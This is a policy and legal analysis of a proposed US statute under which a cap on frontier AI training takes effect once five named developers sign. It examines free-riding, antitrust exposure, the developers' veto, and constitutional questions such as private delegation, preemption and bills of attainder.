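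These experiments support a threshold that includes every important firm, as long as every firm gains from the rule. They also suggest that a lower threshold will fail more often than the simple theory predicts, because some parties would rather have no rule than let an outsider profit from it. Company directors may care less about fairness than students do, but they have a commercial reason to mind if a competitor gets ahead.

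A statute would also give firms less chance to learn. In the 0.4 version of the Amsterdam experiment, groups in which all four players volunteered went ahead only about half the time in the first ten rounds, compared with 86 percent in the last ten. Such groups in the 0.65 version went ahead nearly 90 percent of the time from the start, so inexperience seems to matter most when the gain from cooperating is modest. The terms also matter. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that few players joined when members had to do everything that would benefit the group. A strict training limit would make similarly heavy demands.

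### Where the game differs from a race

In the five-firm game, an outsider benefits from its rivals' restraint only because accidents become less likely. In a race to build the most capable model, it could also take their customers, staff and investors. Suppose the outsider takes 1 from each accepter. With a threshold of four, the accepters' gain falls from 1 to 0 and the outsider's rises from 4 to 8. The four then have no reason to accept, and if the outsider took any more, they would be worse off than with no rule. Relief given only to accepters would have to be worth more than 6, instead of more than 2, to bring in the fifth firm.

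With a threshold of five, all five firms have accepted the limit when the rule starts, but one could still secretly break it. The threshold does not prevent this, because it has already been met by the time anyone cheats. In the original game, cheating raises a firm's gain from 2 to 4. In the race, it raises the gain from 2 to 8, because the cheater's four rivals are holding back. If regulators catch half of all cheaters, the penalty needed to deter cheating is more than 4 in the original game and more than 12 in the race.

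Enforcement can also make an agreement harder to start. In an experiment by McEvoy and co-authors (2008), when members could break their commitments and had to pay for their own enforcement, they supplied less of the public good. This was partly because the extra cost meant more members had to join before the agreement was worthwhile. Supply rose significantly when the agreement required everyone to join. If AI developers had to pay for their own compliance inspections, each would want more of its rivals to sign first.

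The game also assumes that every acceptance is worth the same. If any one developer could cause the disaster alone, the first four acceptances might be worth nothing and the fifth worth 5 to every firm. If only four firms accepted under a threshold of four, each would give up 3 and gain nothing. With no threshold, a firm that trusted the other four to accept would accept too, since it would gain 5 and give up 3. A threshold of five would still be useful, because without one the first firms to sign would bear the losses from the limit while they waited for the last.

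## How firms differ from governments as the parties a law waits for

The five-firm game assumes that a limit on training can't take effect until the firms accept it. A treaty does have to wait for governments, because it normally binds only the states that consent to it, but a legislature can bind firms without their consent. Congress can impose a training limit on American developers just as it sets emission standards for carmakers. If it waits for their consent anyway, it gives up some control over the rule and should get something in return.

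### Four reasons to ask

EPA sought carmakers' agreement to the clean-car program because it lacked the legal power to impose the program itself. Fern (1997), in *The Crafting of the National Low-Emission Vehicle Program*, wrote that the agency had used tools from private contracts to try to get around limits set by Congress. She thought this made regulation more flexible but could leave EPA less able to balance all public and private interests. A similar lack of power could justify an agreement between AI developers and a federal department that has no new statute to rely on, but it is a poor reason to make a statute wait for developers' signatures, because Congress does not lack that power.

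A shortage of votes is a better reason to make a law wait for companies' acceptance. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled under Republicans. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and could pass a bill, though the White House might oppose it. A legislator who would not impose a limit on unwilling companies might vote for one that takes effect only after they accept it.

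A conditional statute needs the same majorities and the same presidential signature as any other. The condition helps a bill pass only if the companies' objections are what is holding it up, and in September 2026 that was not obvious. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development on a single Saturday. President Trump called the safety concerns a "hoax," according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Endorsing a slowdown in general commits a company to less than supporting a particular bill does, and some of these companies may yet lobby against one. On the public record, though, the president was the one withholding consent.

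Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that because laws take time to pass, companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). His argument supports acting without a statute, but a conditional statute takes just as long to pass as an ordinary one and then has to wait for developers to sign.

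Congress cannot order a company in Beijing to stop training, and Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China. The Chinese company's consent is therefore worth having. But the Chinese government could overrule the company at any time, so a promise from the government would be worth much more. A developer in a friendly country, such as Cohere in Canada, is an intermediate case because Congress can't easily stop it from training at home but can make the limit a condition of selling in the United States.

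The last reason is that regulators need developers' help to measure what they are limiting. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a satellite can count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

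Penalties do not guarantee that developers will provide useful information. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one for its own use. He also finds that developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Developers' cooperation is therefore valuable, and Congress should let them help write the rules for measuring computation, but it need not let them decide whether the limit takes effect.

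### Companies and governments as signatories

Promises are easier to enforce against companies than against governments. An international court can usually hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the other parties to a treaty often have to rely on retaliation or withdrawal. A federal court can fine an American company or order it to stop a training run without the company's consent.

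But companies can also move. A developer can train a model in any country with enough chips and electricity. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. An agreement can cover what a company and its subsidiaries do anywhere in the world, and the company can agree in advance to answer for it in an American court. This is an advantage of consent, although Congress could get much of it with a statute that expressly covers foreign training by American companies.

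New countries rarely appear, and none has joined the United Nations since the start of 2021. A company, however, can reach the frontier within a few years. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first major funding round in May 2021, and investors valued it at $380 billion by February 2026, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. A statute that listed the leading developers at the start of 2021 would therefore have missed one of today's most important ones.

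Companies also change their names and owners more often than countries do. Elon Musk's AI company, long known as xAI, is now SpaceXAI. When the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia took over its treaty commitments. A merged company also normally inherits the contracts of both firms, but a company that buys another's models and chips usually takes on only the obligations it agrees to take. A developer could therefore sign a training limit, sell its most advanced work to an affiliate that had not signed, and technically keep its promise. To prevent this, the agreement has to bind affiliates and anyone who acquires the models.

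A government that signs a treaty answers to its legislature or its voters, while a company's directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to coordinated slowdowns, lists these duties among the legal risks of joining one. Courts usually defer to directors' business judgment, so a shareholder lawsuit would be hard to win if the board could show what the company gained. Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most because the company is a public benefit corporation. Dubach explains that such a corporation must consider a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns.

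Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic also warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. On November 30, Amodei said that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model until January, and its shares rose 5 percent. One day's trading after a volatile first week is weak evidence of how investors would react to a binding limit. A mandate would largely spare directors this conflict, because shareholders can hardly object to a board that obeys the law.

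Governments and firms also gain different things by accepting limits. A country that helps prevent a disaster protects its own population, while a developer that does so mostly protects other people. The developer therefore has more need of a private gain, such as relief from state law, predictable rules or limits on its rivals.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Competitors can break the law by privately agreeing to limits. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that an agreement among developers to pause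 could fall under the per se rule, since they would be promising one another to stop developing and releasing products.

Safety might not be a defense even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damage it caused. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

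Felstead shows how the legal risk varies with the design. He starts from a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, it runs little legal risk, but its rivals may continue their work. If each company signs separately with a common auditor that can order pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies, though one company's failed test still holds back another's products. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk, because the features that would make it work, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence that the companies agreed to restrict output.

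The five-developer statute resembles the auditor version, with the Secretary of Commerce in the auditor's place. Felstead argues that a direct mandate would remove most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. A conditional statute is less clearly safe, because each company chooses whether to accept the limit and may base that choice on what its rivals do. Congress should therefore state that signing and obeying the agreement do not violate federal or state antitrust law. The 1937 coal act gave code members similar protection. Companies may generally lobby Congress together, but that freedom would not cover a private deal to slow down until the statute took effect.

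Antitrust specialists disagree about how serious the legal danger is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasized writing safety protocols together and let slower releases follow.

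Clubic also describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. An AI agreement should avoid the same mistake by setting a maximum for training and leaving each company free to be more cautious.

Companies that want to coordinate before Congress imposes a mandate have three main legal routes.

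| Route | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption by statute | Congress protects defined conduct from federal, state and private lawsuits | Supporters need enough votes to pass it |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan | States and private parties can still sue |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The government sponsors the agreement, and companies that follow it have a defense in antitrust suits | The agreement must serve national defense, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive option would work |

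The federal government used the Defense Production Act this way in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more goods to hospitals, so using the same power to slow an industry would be unusual.

The Justice Department seems open to requests for a review letter. Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq notes that this statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not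 replaced them by mid-2026, as aicentral reports in *The "Safety" Cartel*.

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and said that some useful coordination "will require government support." He wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" from antitrust law, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that development should be slower. He said his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. His colleague Chris Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety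 for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so.

Altman and Amodei are probably both right, but about different activities. Companies can share information about attacks and dangerous behavior under something like the 2014 statement, so the "safety conversations" Amodei mentions are the part of his plan that least needs a waiver. But companies would take a serious risk by agreeing privately on how fast to improve their models.

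By October, AI companies had expanded their request, asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that asking for regulation and an exemption together "sure sounds like moat-digging." *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed holding safety talks without an exemption.

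### The veto objection

Ferguson worried about large companies that want both regulation and permission to cooperate. A broader objection is that if a law waits for such companies to accept it, the companies it would limit decide whether it takes effect. They can then delay it, dilute it, or use it against smaller rivals.

The companies decide whether the rule takes effect, but Congress sets the consequences if they refuse. They lose little by refusing if state law stays in force, but much more if a default ban on training above the limit starts on a fixed date.

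The ban works as a threat only against companies it would hurt. A developer whose models were far below the limit would lose nothing under the ban, and it could refuse to sign to stop its more advanced rivals. Congress could solve this by requiring signatures only from companies already close to the limit.

Critics can object that a Congress with enough votes for a ban could impose the limit itself. That is often true, but a ban is easier to write than a workable limit, and some legislators might support a ban only because they expect the companies to sign before it starts. It is harder to answer the objection that a threatened ban gives companies a reason to seek its repeal before the starting date, which a later Congress can grant. Food companies got their federal override while Connecticut's labeling law still depended on other states to take effect.

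Congress can limit delay with a deadline. EPA gave carmakers and states about 11 weeks from the signing of the final rule to its in-effect finding. The invented statute allows two years, which is too long for AI. Felstead cites a finding by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. If that continued for two years, the length would increase 64-fold. Amodei warned that a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. A three-month deadline would fit these estimates better, but companies can meet it only if the full text of the agreement is ready when the period begins.

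Dilution is harder to prevent. EPA stopped companies from bargaining over its final text by refusing to change it, but companies can bargain earlier, while officials are still writing. If all five developers must sign, the drafters have to choose a limit that the least willing developer will accept. Lobbyists weaken ordinary laws too, but a company that loses the argument still has to obey. Lowering the threshold to four signatures would reduce each company's power but bring back free-riding. A harsh fallback is a better remedy, because the least willing company will accept a stricter limit if it expects something worse otherwise.

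Economists have long accused large companies of wanting to hurt smaller ones, and George Stigler argued in the 1970s that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies a related idea to Amodei's plan for evaluators. Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on competitors, which could give Anthropic an advantage if the burden is heavier for them. The newspaper borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" for laws supported by both moral campaigners and people who profit from them, and adds that in this case the two are the same person. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies" protected by an antitrust waiver.

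Amodei had already answered a version of this charge on X, in a post archived by The Code. He pointed out that California's law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic wanted to slow the very best models without restricting companies that were catching up. This is a strong reply to the claim that he wants a cartel, because a cartel raises prices by restricting output, which is hard to sustain if outsiders can still expand. But the exemption also weakens the limit, because a company that is catching up eventually reaches the frontier, and the rule must then apply to it.

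Amodei's answer is weaker on the cost of compliance. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. If regulators came to expect evaluation on that scale, few smaller companies could afford it. Congress could avoid this by paying for the evaluators itself and charging developers a fee based on revenue. Public funding would also address a concern raised by Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who told the Associated Press that auditors would be "company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish their commitments.

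A conditional law offers smaller companies some protection, because an ordinary version binds only the companies that sign. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes promises that restrict the company making them from demands that restrict its competitors. A company that signs a training limit makes the first kind of promise, and it has to accept the burden before it gets anything in return. Smaller companies could still suffer if they couldn't afford to sign and Congress gave only signatories relief from state law. Their version of the agreement would need to be cheap enough to give them a real choice.

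The best argument for asking developers to accept limits is that they can agree to things Congress would struggle to impose. They can waive the right to challenge the limits in court, open foreign data centers to inspectors, and extend their promises to subsidiaries around the world. Developers might sue over a mandate, and a judge could suspend it during the case. A signed agreement might take effect sooner than a mandate if the text were complete and the fallback severe.

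Amodei makes the best argument for a mandate. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he wrote that regulating all American frontier developers is the most effective approach because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily." His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation to do this. A law that waits for signatures gives the most power to the company that least wants the limit, and that company may be the most important one to restrain.

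For American developers, the argument for a mandate is stronger when Congress has the votes to pass one. Congress could still rely on companies' consent where a mandate works poorly. For example, it could impose a basic training limit on every frontier developer and offer further relief to those that sign a broader agreement covering their foreign operations. A company that refused to sign would not get the extra relief but would still have to obey the limit.

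## Whether US constitutional law lets private firms start a law

If the five-developer statute took effect, a state that lost its AI safety laws could sue, arguing that Congress had let five companies make federal law. Supreme Court precedent mostly favors the statute. The Court has let Congress make laws depend on outside events and on votes by the people affected, but it has not let companies write binding rules for their competitors.

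### Laws that wait for an event

In 1810 Britain and France were at war, and both were seizing American merchant ships. Congress had let a ban on trade with both countries expire. To pressure them, it provided that if one stopped violating American neutral trade and the other did not follow within three months, the ban would revive against the other. That November, President James Madison proclaimed that France had complied. Officials later seized cargo that the ship *Aurora* had brought from Liverpool, and its owner argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court held that Congress could revive a law conditionally as well as outright.

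The condition in that law was a choice by a foreign government with its own interests. Napoleon could bring an American ban on British goods into force by changing French policy. Madison relied on a letter from the French foreign minister, but Napoleon may not have changed the policy much, since France went on seizing American ships. The Secretary of Commerce could make a similar mistake by counting the developers' signatures without checking what they had signed.

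The president had to use more judgment in *Field v. Clark* (1892). Congress let in sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods free of duty, but told the president to suspend this exemption for any country whose duties on American goods he considered unequal and unreasonable. The Court held that the president was only identifying the event that Congress had made the law depend on. Two justices thought Congress had given him too much power, but agreed with the outcome on other grounds.

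*J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) concerned a law that let the president change a tariff by up to half to equalize production costs at home and abroad. Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress may give an official such discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. He added that a legislature can let local residents vote on whether a law takes effect. In his view, those residents do not make the law, because the legislature has already made it and they decide only whether it takes effect.

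### Votes by the people affected

The Court applied Taft's reasoning to an industry in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939). A 1935 law let the secretary of agriculture designate tobacco auction markets where nobody could sell tobacco until a federal inspector had certified it, but only if two-thirds of the growers who voted were in favor. Warehouse operators and auctioneers in North Carolina objected, but the Court held that Congress had written the regulation itself and had merely withheld it from markets where growers did not want it.

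*United States v. Rock Royal* (1939) concerned a New York-area milk marketing order that required producers' approval. The Court reasoned that Congress could have imposed the order without anyone's approval, so it could also make approval a condition. The same reasoning supports the five-developer statute, because Congress could override state AI laws without any developer's consent.

The developers' signatures seem less troubling than the tobacco and milk votes in one respect, because the developers would be accepting limits on themselves, while growers and dairy farmers were voting on rules that mainly restricted other businesses. But in those earlier cases an official also had to choose the tobacco market or issue the milk order. The growers could block the regulation but not start it alone. Five signatures might start the AI statute whether or not the Secretary wanted it.

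### When companies write the rules

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down the labor provisions of the first coal act. Producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal could agree with representatives of most miners on maximum hours, and other producers then had to follow the agreement or pay a heavy tax. Wage agreements worked similarly within each district. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) quotes the Court as calling this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form." The Court objected that these producers might have interests opposed to those of the competitors they regulated. It therefore found a violation of due process as well as an improper transfer of legislative power.

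Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld the price rules of the second coal act. Boards of producers still proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The boards helped regulate the industry but were subordinate to the commission.

A company may therefore propose a rule for an agency to adopt, and may accept or refuse a rule that Congress or an agency has written, but it may not decide on its own what its competitors must do. Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* quotes a similar distinction from a federal appeals court, which allows a private body to help an agency but not to create the law or keep full discretion over regulations.

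*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) made the test for private parties that help agencies easier to pass. Telecommunications companies pay into a federal fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private nonprofit corporation estimates the fund's expenses, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the payments. *Article I*, a Harvard Law Review comment, explains that an appeals court had struck down the system because Congress's broad grant of power to the FCC was combined with the FCC's reliance on the corporation. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three.

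The challengers complained that the FCC simply approved whatever the corporation gave it. The Court found it sufficient that the corporation's recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given." An agency can therefore accept an industry draft unchanged if it has the power to refuse it.

### The dispute over horse racing

Judges now disagree about how much control an agency must have over a private body that both proposes and enforces rules. In 2020 Congress replaced state-by-state regulation of thoroughbred racing with national rules on doping and safety. A private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, proposes the rules and investigates violations under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Four of the Authority's nine board members come from the racing industry.

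The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down the original law in November 2022 because the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the act and could not rewrite the authority's rules to suit its own policy. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have upheld it, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

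The courts split over enforcement. The authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue people in federal court without asking the FTC first. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the FTC's power to review a penalty afterward was not enough. A penalty usually takes effect at once, and someone under investigation may settle before the FTC sees the case. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in December 2025, noting that the FTC could review each penalty afresh and could issue a rule requiring the authority to get permission before acting.

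Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, defend the law for the US government with the example of a jockey who whips a horse too often. The authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, and an FTC judge can then watch the same video and decide the case again. They argue that the authority has, in practice, only made a recommendation. The example is a fair answer to the claim that the law can never be applied constitutionally, which the challengers have to prove, but it does not cover a trainer who has been suspended for months while waiting for a decision.

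Sauer and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case and put the Sixth Circuit one on hold. The petitions were still pending on September 8, 2026, and the Fifth Circuit had suspended its own ruling.

This dispute barely affects the five-developer statute, because a federal official would enforce the agreements in court. It would matter if Congress let a private evaluator order a developer to stop training. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, such an order might be unlawful if it took effect before an official reviewed it. Congress could avoid the problem by having the evaluator recommend a pause and the Secretary order it.

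Congress might not avoid the constitutional problem by giving the government more control over the evaluator. A corporation that Congress creates for public purposes, with a board that the government permanently controls, may count as part of the government. Its leaders might then have to be appointed as federal officers. Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks the Court's docket, lists a separate petition that makes this argument about the racing authority.

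### The five-developer statute under these cases

The five-developer statute specifies the limit, the companies that must sign, and what happens to state law, so the developers can only say yes or no. That puts them in much the same position as the tobacco growers. *The Brig Aurora* also allows Congress to make a law take effect based on a decision made entirely outside the government.

A challenger would probably focus on the in-effect finding. If the Secretary *must* publish it after five valid signatures, state law can stop applying without any official deciding that it should. The challenger could cite the "say-so" language in *Consumers' Research*. The government could reply that an agency needs the final say only when a private party is doing the government's work, and that a company accepting limits on itself is not doing that work. This reply is persuasive, but the Supreme Court has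 not ruled on a modern statute that private companies could put into effect by themselves.

Changing "must" to "may" would give the Secretary discretion but create a different problem. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Court struck down a law that let the president cancel particular spending items and tax breaks after signing them into law. The Court distinguished *Field v. Clark*, the tariff case, partly because the president there had a duty to act once he had made the required finding. *Clinton* does not decide the matter, because the Secretary would be displacing state laws rather than canceling parts of a federal one, but it still favors a duty to publish over an open choice. The safest wording would require the finding only after the Secretary had verified that each agreement matched the statute's text and bound the right company.

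A developer that wanted relief might also complain that a rival had blocked it by refusing to sign. Two old zoning cases are relevant to that complaint.

- In 1917 the Court upheld a Chicago ordinance that banned billboards on residential blocks unless the owners of most of the frontage consented.
- In 1928 it struck down a Seattle ordinance that let neighbors prevent a home for elderly poor people from being built.

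Chicago could have banned the billboards outright, so the neighbors were only lifting a valid restriction. In the Seattle case, the Court did not think the city had shown a good reason to exclude the home, and neighbors could veto the home out of selfishness. The AI statute is closer to the Chicago ordinance if the state laws are valid, because signatures would only lift restrictions that could otherwise remain.

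The statute also lets a company exceed the training limit with federal approval, so Congress should tell the Secretary how to decide. A standard such as "no unreasonable risk to public safety" would probably be enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has upheld a power to set "fair and equitable" prices, and Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* reports that the justices declined a chance to change or replace the intelligible-principle test. But three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*, so Congress would be wise to be more specific.

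### If the developers draft the limits

If Congress asks developers to set the amount of computation in a law, whether that is constitutional depends on who can change the developers' draft and who has to obey it.

| Who decides the limit | Who must obey | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | The five companies, after all sign | *Currin*, *The Brig Aurora* | Valid |
| Congress | All five companies, after four sign | *Rock Royal* | Probably valid |
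| Developers propose, and an agency can rewrite | Every frontier developer | *Sunshine Anthracite* | Valid |
| Developers and an agency, each with a veto | The five companies | A 2013 ruling on Amtrak | Doubtful |
| Developers alone | Every frontier developer | *Carter Coal* | Invalid |
| Developers alone | The five companies | No close precedent | Probably invalid |

In the last version, the companies restrict only themselves, so a competitor could not complain as the smaller coal producers did. But everyone else would lose state protections because of their agreement. Five developers could choose a limit far above anything they planned to train and get the same relief from state law as if they had accepted a strict one. Deciding how much federal safety regulation the public gets in exchange for losing state law looks much more like making law than accepting it.

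The Amtrak ruling shows why a negotiated limit can also be risky. A 2008 law told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to develop performance standards for passenger trains together. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., treated Amtrak as a private company and struck down the arrangement because the agency could not adopt its own version without Amtrak's permission. The Supreme Court threw out that decision in 2015 because Amtrak counts as part of the government for this purpose, so it never decided whether a private company could have such a veto.

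Under *Sunshine Anthracite*, the Secretary must be free to rewrite the developers' draft, and the five-developer statute requires that the developers then be free to reject the Secretary's version. If the two sides kept exchanging drafts until both were satisfied, a court might see joint lawmaking of the kind the appeals court rejected. The Secretary can reduce this risk by considering the developers' suggestions, publishing a final text, and only then asking for signatures, as EPA did with the carmakers.

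### What federal law must regulate

Even if the statute survived the private-delegation challenge, the states could still raise their other main objection, that Congress was giving orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped most states from authorizing sports betting. Congress could have banned sports betting directly, but it could not tell New Jersey's legislature which laws to pass. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the Court's opinion that a valid preemption provision must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must regulate private actors, not states.

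The provision's wording is not decisive. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes or services, which sounds like an order to states. Alito accepted it because in substance it gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to certain federal constraints. Congress could likewise describe relief under the AI statute as a developer's right to train and release models free of state safety laws as long as it obeys the federal limit.

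This should satisfy *Murphy* for companies that sign. A sixth developer outside the agreement is a harder case, since it would escape state law without accepting any federal limit. The airline example can be read to mean that a federal right is enough, even without a new duty. On Fu and Phillips-Robins' stricter view, federal law would also have to regulate the sixth developer in some way. Congress could satisfy both readings by limiting relief from state law to signatories or by imposing at least a basic safety duty on every frontier developer.

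State lawyers might add that the Constitution makes federal laws supreme, but not contracts between the government and companies. The Court rejected a similar argument in *Coventry Health Care v. Nevils* (2017). A federal statute provides that certain terms in federal employees' health insurance contracts override state law. The Court held unanimously that the statute itself overrides state law, even though the contracts determine what the statute covers. A federal agency had negotiated those contracts, so the case supports agreements signed with the Secretary better than a text the developers wrote among themselves.

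### Naming five companies

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that single out a person or group for punishment without a trial. A law can name someone without being a bill of attainder. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that gave the government custody of Richard Nixon's presidential papers, because it found that Congress had a legitimate, nonpunitive reason to treat him differently.

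Congress has also passed laws that name specific companies. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 listed the Bell telephone companies and placed special restrictions on them. In 1998, two appeals courts rejected claims that these restrictions were a bill of attainder, meaning a law that punishes named parties without a trial. In December 2024, the appeals court in Washington rejected the same objection to a law naming TikTok and its Chinese owner. The Supreme Court upheld that law a month later but considered only the free speech challenge.

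Under the attainder clause, judges ask whether a burden resembles historical punishments, whether it serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether legislators meant to punish. The five-developer statute does well on all three questions because a company that refuses remains under state law. A default ban on training that applied only to the five named companies would be easier to attack, especially if legislators described it as retribution for an accident. Congress could still defend the ban as a way to prevent future harm, and one that the companies could avoid by signing. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the attainder clause protects corporations, although lower courts have often assumed or held that it does.

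Equal-treatment claims are usually weaker. Courts uphold economic distinctions if Congress could have had any rational reason for them. In 1957 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that exempted American Express money orders by name. It overruled that decision in 1976, when it let New Orleans ban most pushcarts from the French Quarter while exempting long-established vendors. Congress could reasonably start with the five largest developers, but it would have more trouble justifying a closed list that never let a sixth company of the same size sign and get the same relief. Defining a class of eligible companies instead would mostly avoid that legal risk.

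### Rights that a developer might sign away

The government may also want signatories to open their data centers to inspectors, hand over confidential test results, or promise not to sue. Companies often give up legal rights in settlements. But under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, the government sometimes cannot require a company to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if it could refuse to provide the benefit.

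Requiring a company to express an opinion is especially risky. In 2013 the Supreme Court considered a law that required groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for but could not make the groups profess a belief as their own. EPA's requirement that carmakers declare their support for the clean-car program would face a serious challenge under that decision. A promise not to challenge the AI statute would protect it better than a declaration of support, and would not require a developer to say anything it did not believe.

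A company's promise not to sue can be valid if the company makes it knowingly and voluntarily. The Court accepted such a promise in *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987), in which a man agreed not to sue a town if prosecutors dropped a criminal charge against him. But in 1922 it held that a state could not make an out-of-state company give up access to federal courts as a condition of doing business there. Developers could probably waive challenges to the training limit itself, but a waiver of every future lawsuit against the government would be much harder to defend.

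Horse racing raises the same issue less formally. People who enter a covered race agree to follow the authority's procedures, and FBT Gibbons calls it an open question whether they have knowingly and voluntarily waived their rights. A developer's lawyers would have read a written waiver and negotiated over it, so the company could hardly claim that it did not understand it, though it could still claim that it had no real choice.

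Two Supreme Court cases about business property bear on whether the rules could require inspections or the sharing of trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court allowed the government to require pesticide makers to submit confidential data in return for permission to sell their products, at least where the companies knew in advance how officials could use it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that permission to sell raisins was not a comparable benefit, so the government could not take part of a farmer's crop in return without paying for it. Frontier models are more like the pesticides in *Monsanto* than the raisins in *Horne*, and only the government can provide relief from state law. A court should therefore be willing to uphold safety inspections, but it might reject a requirement to give trade secrets to competitors.

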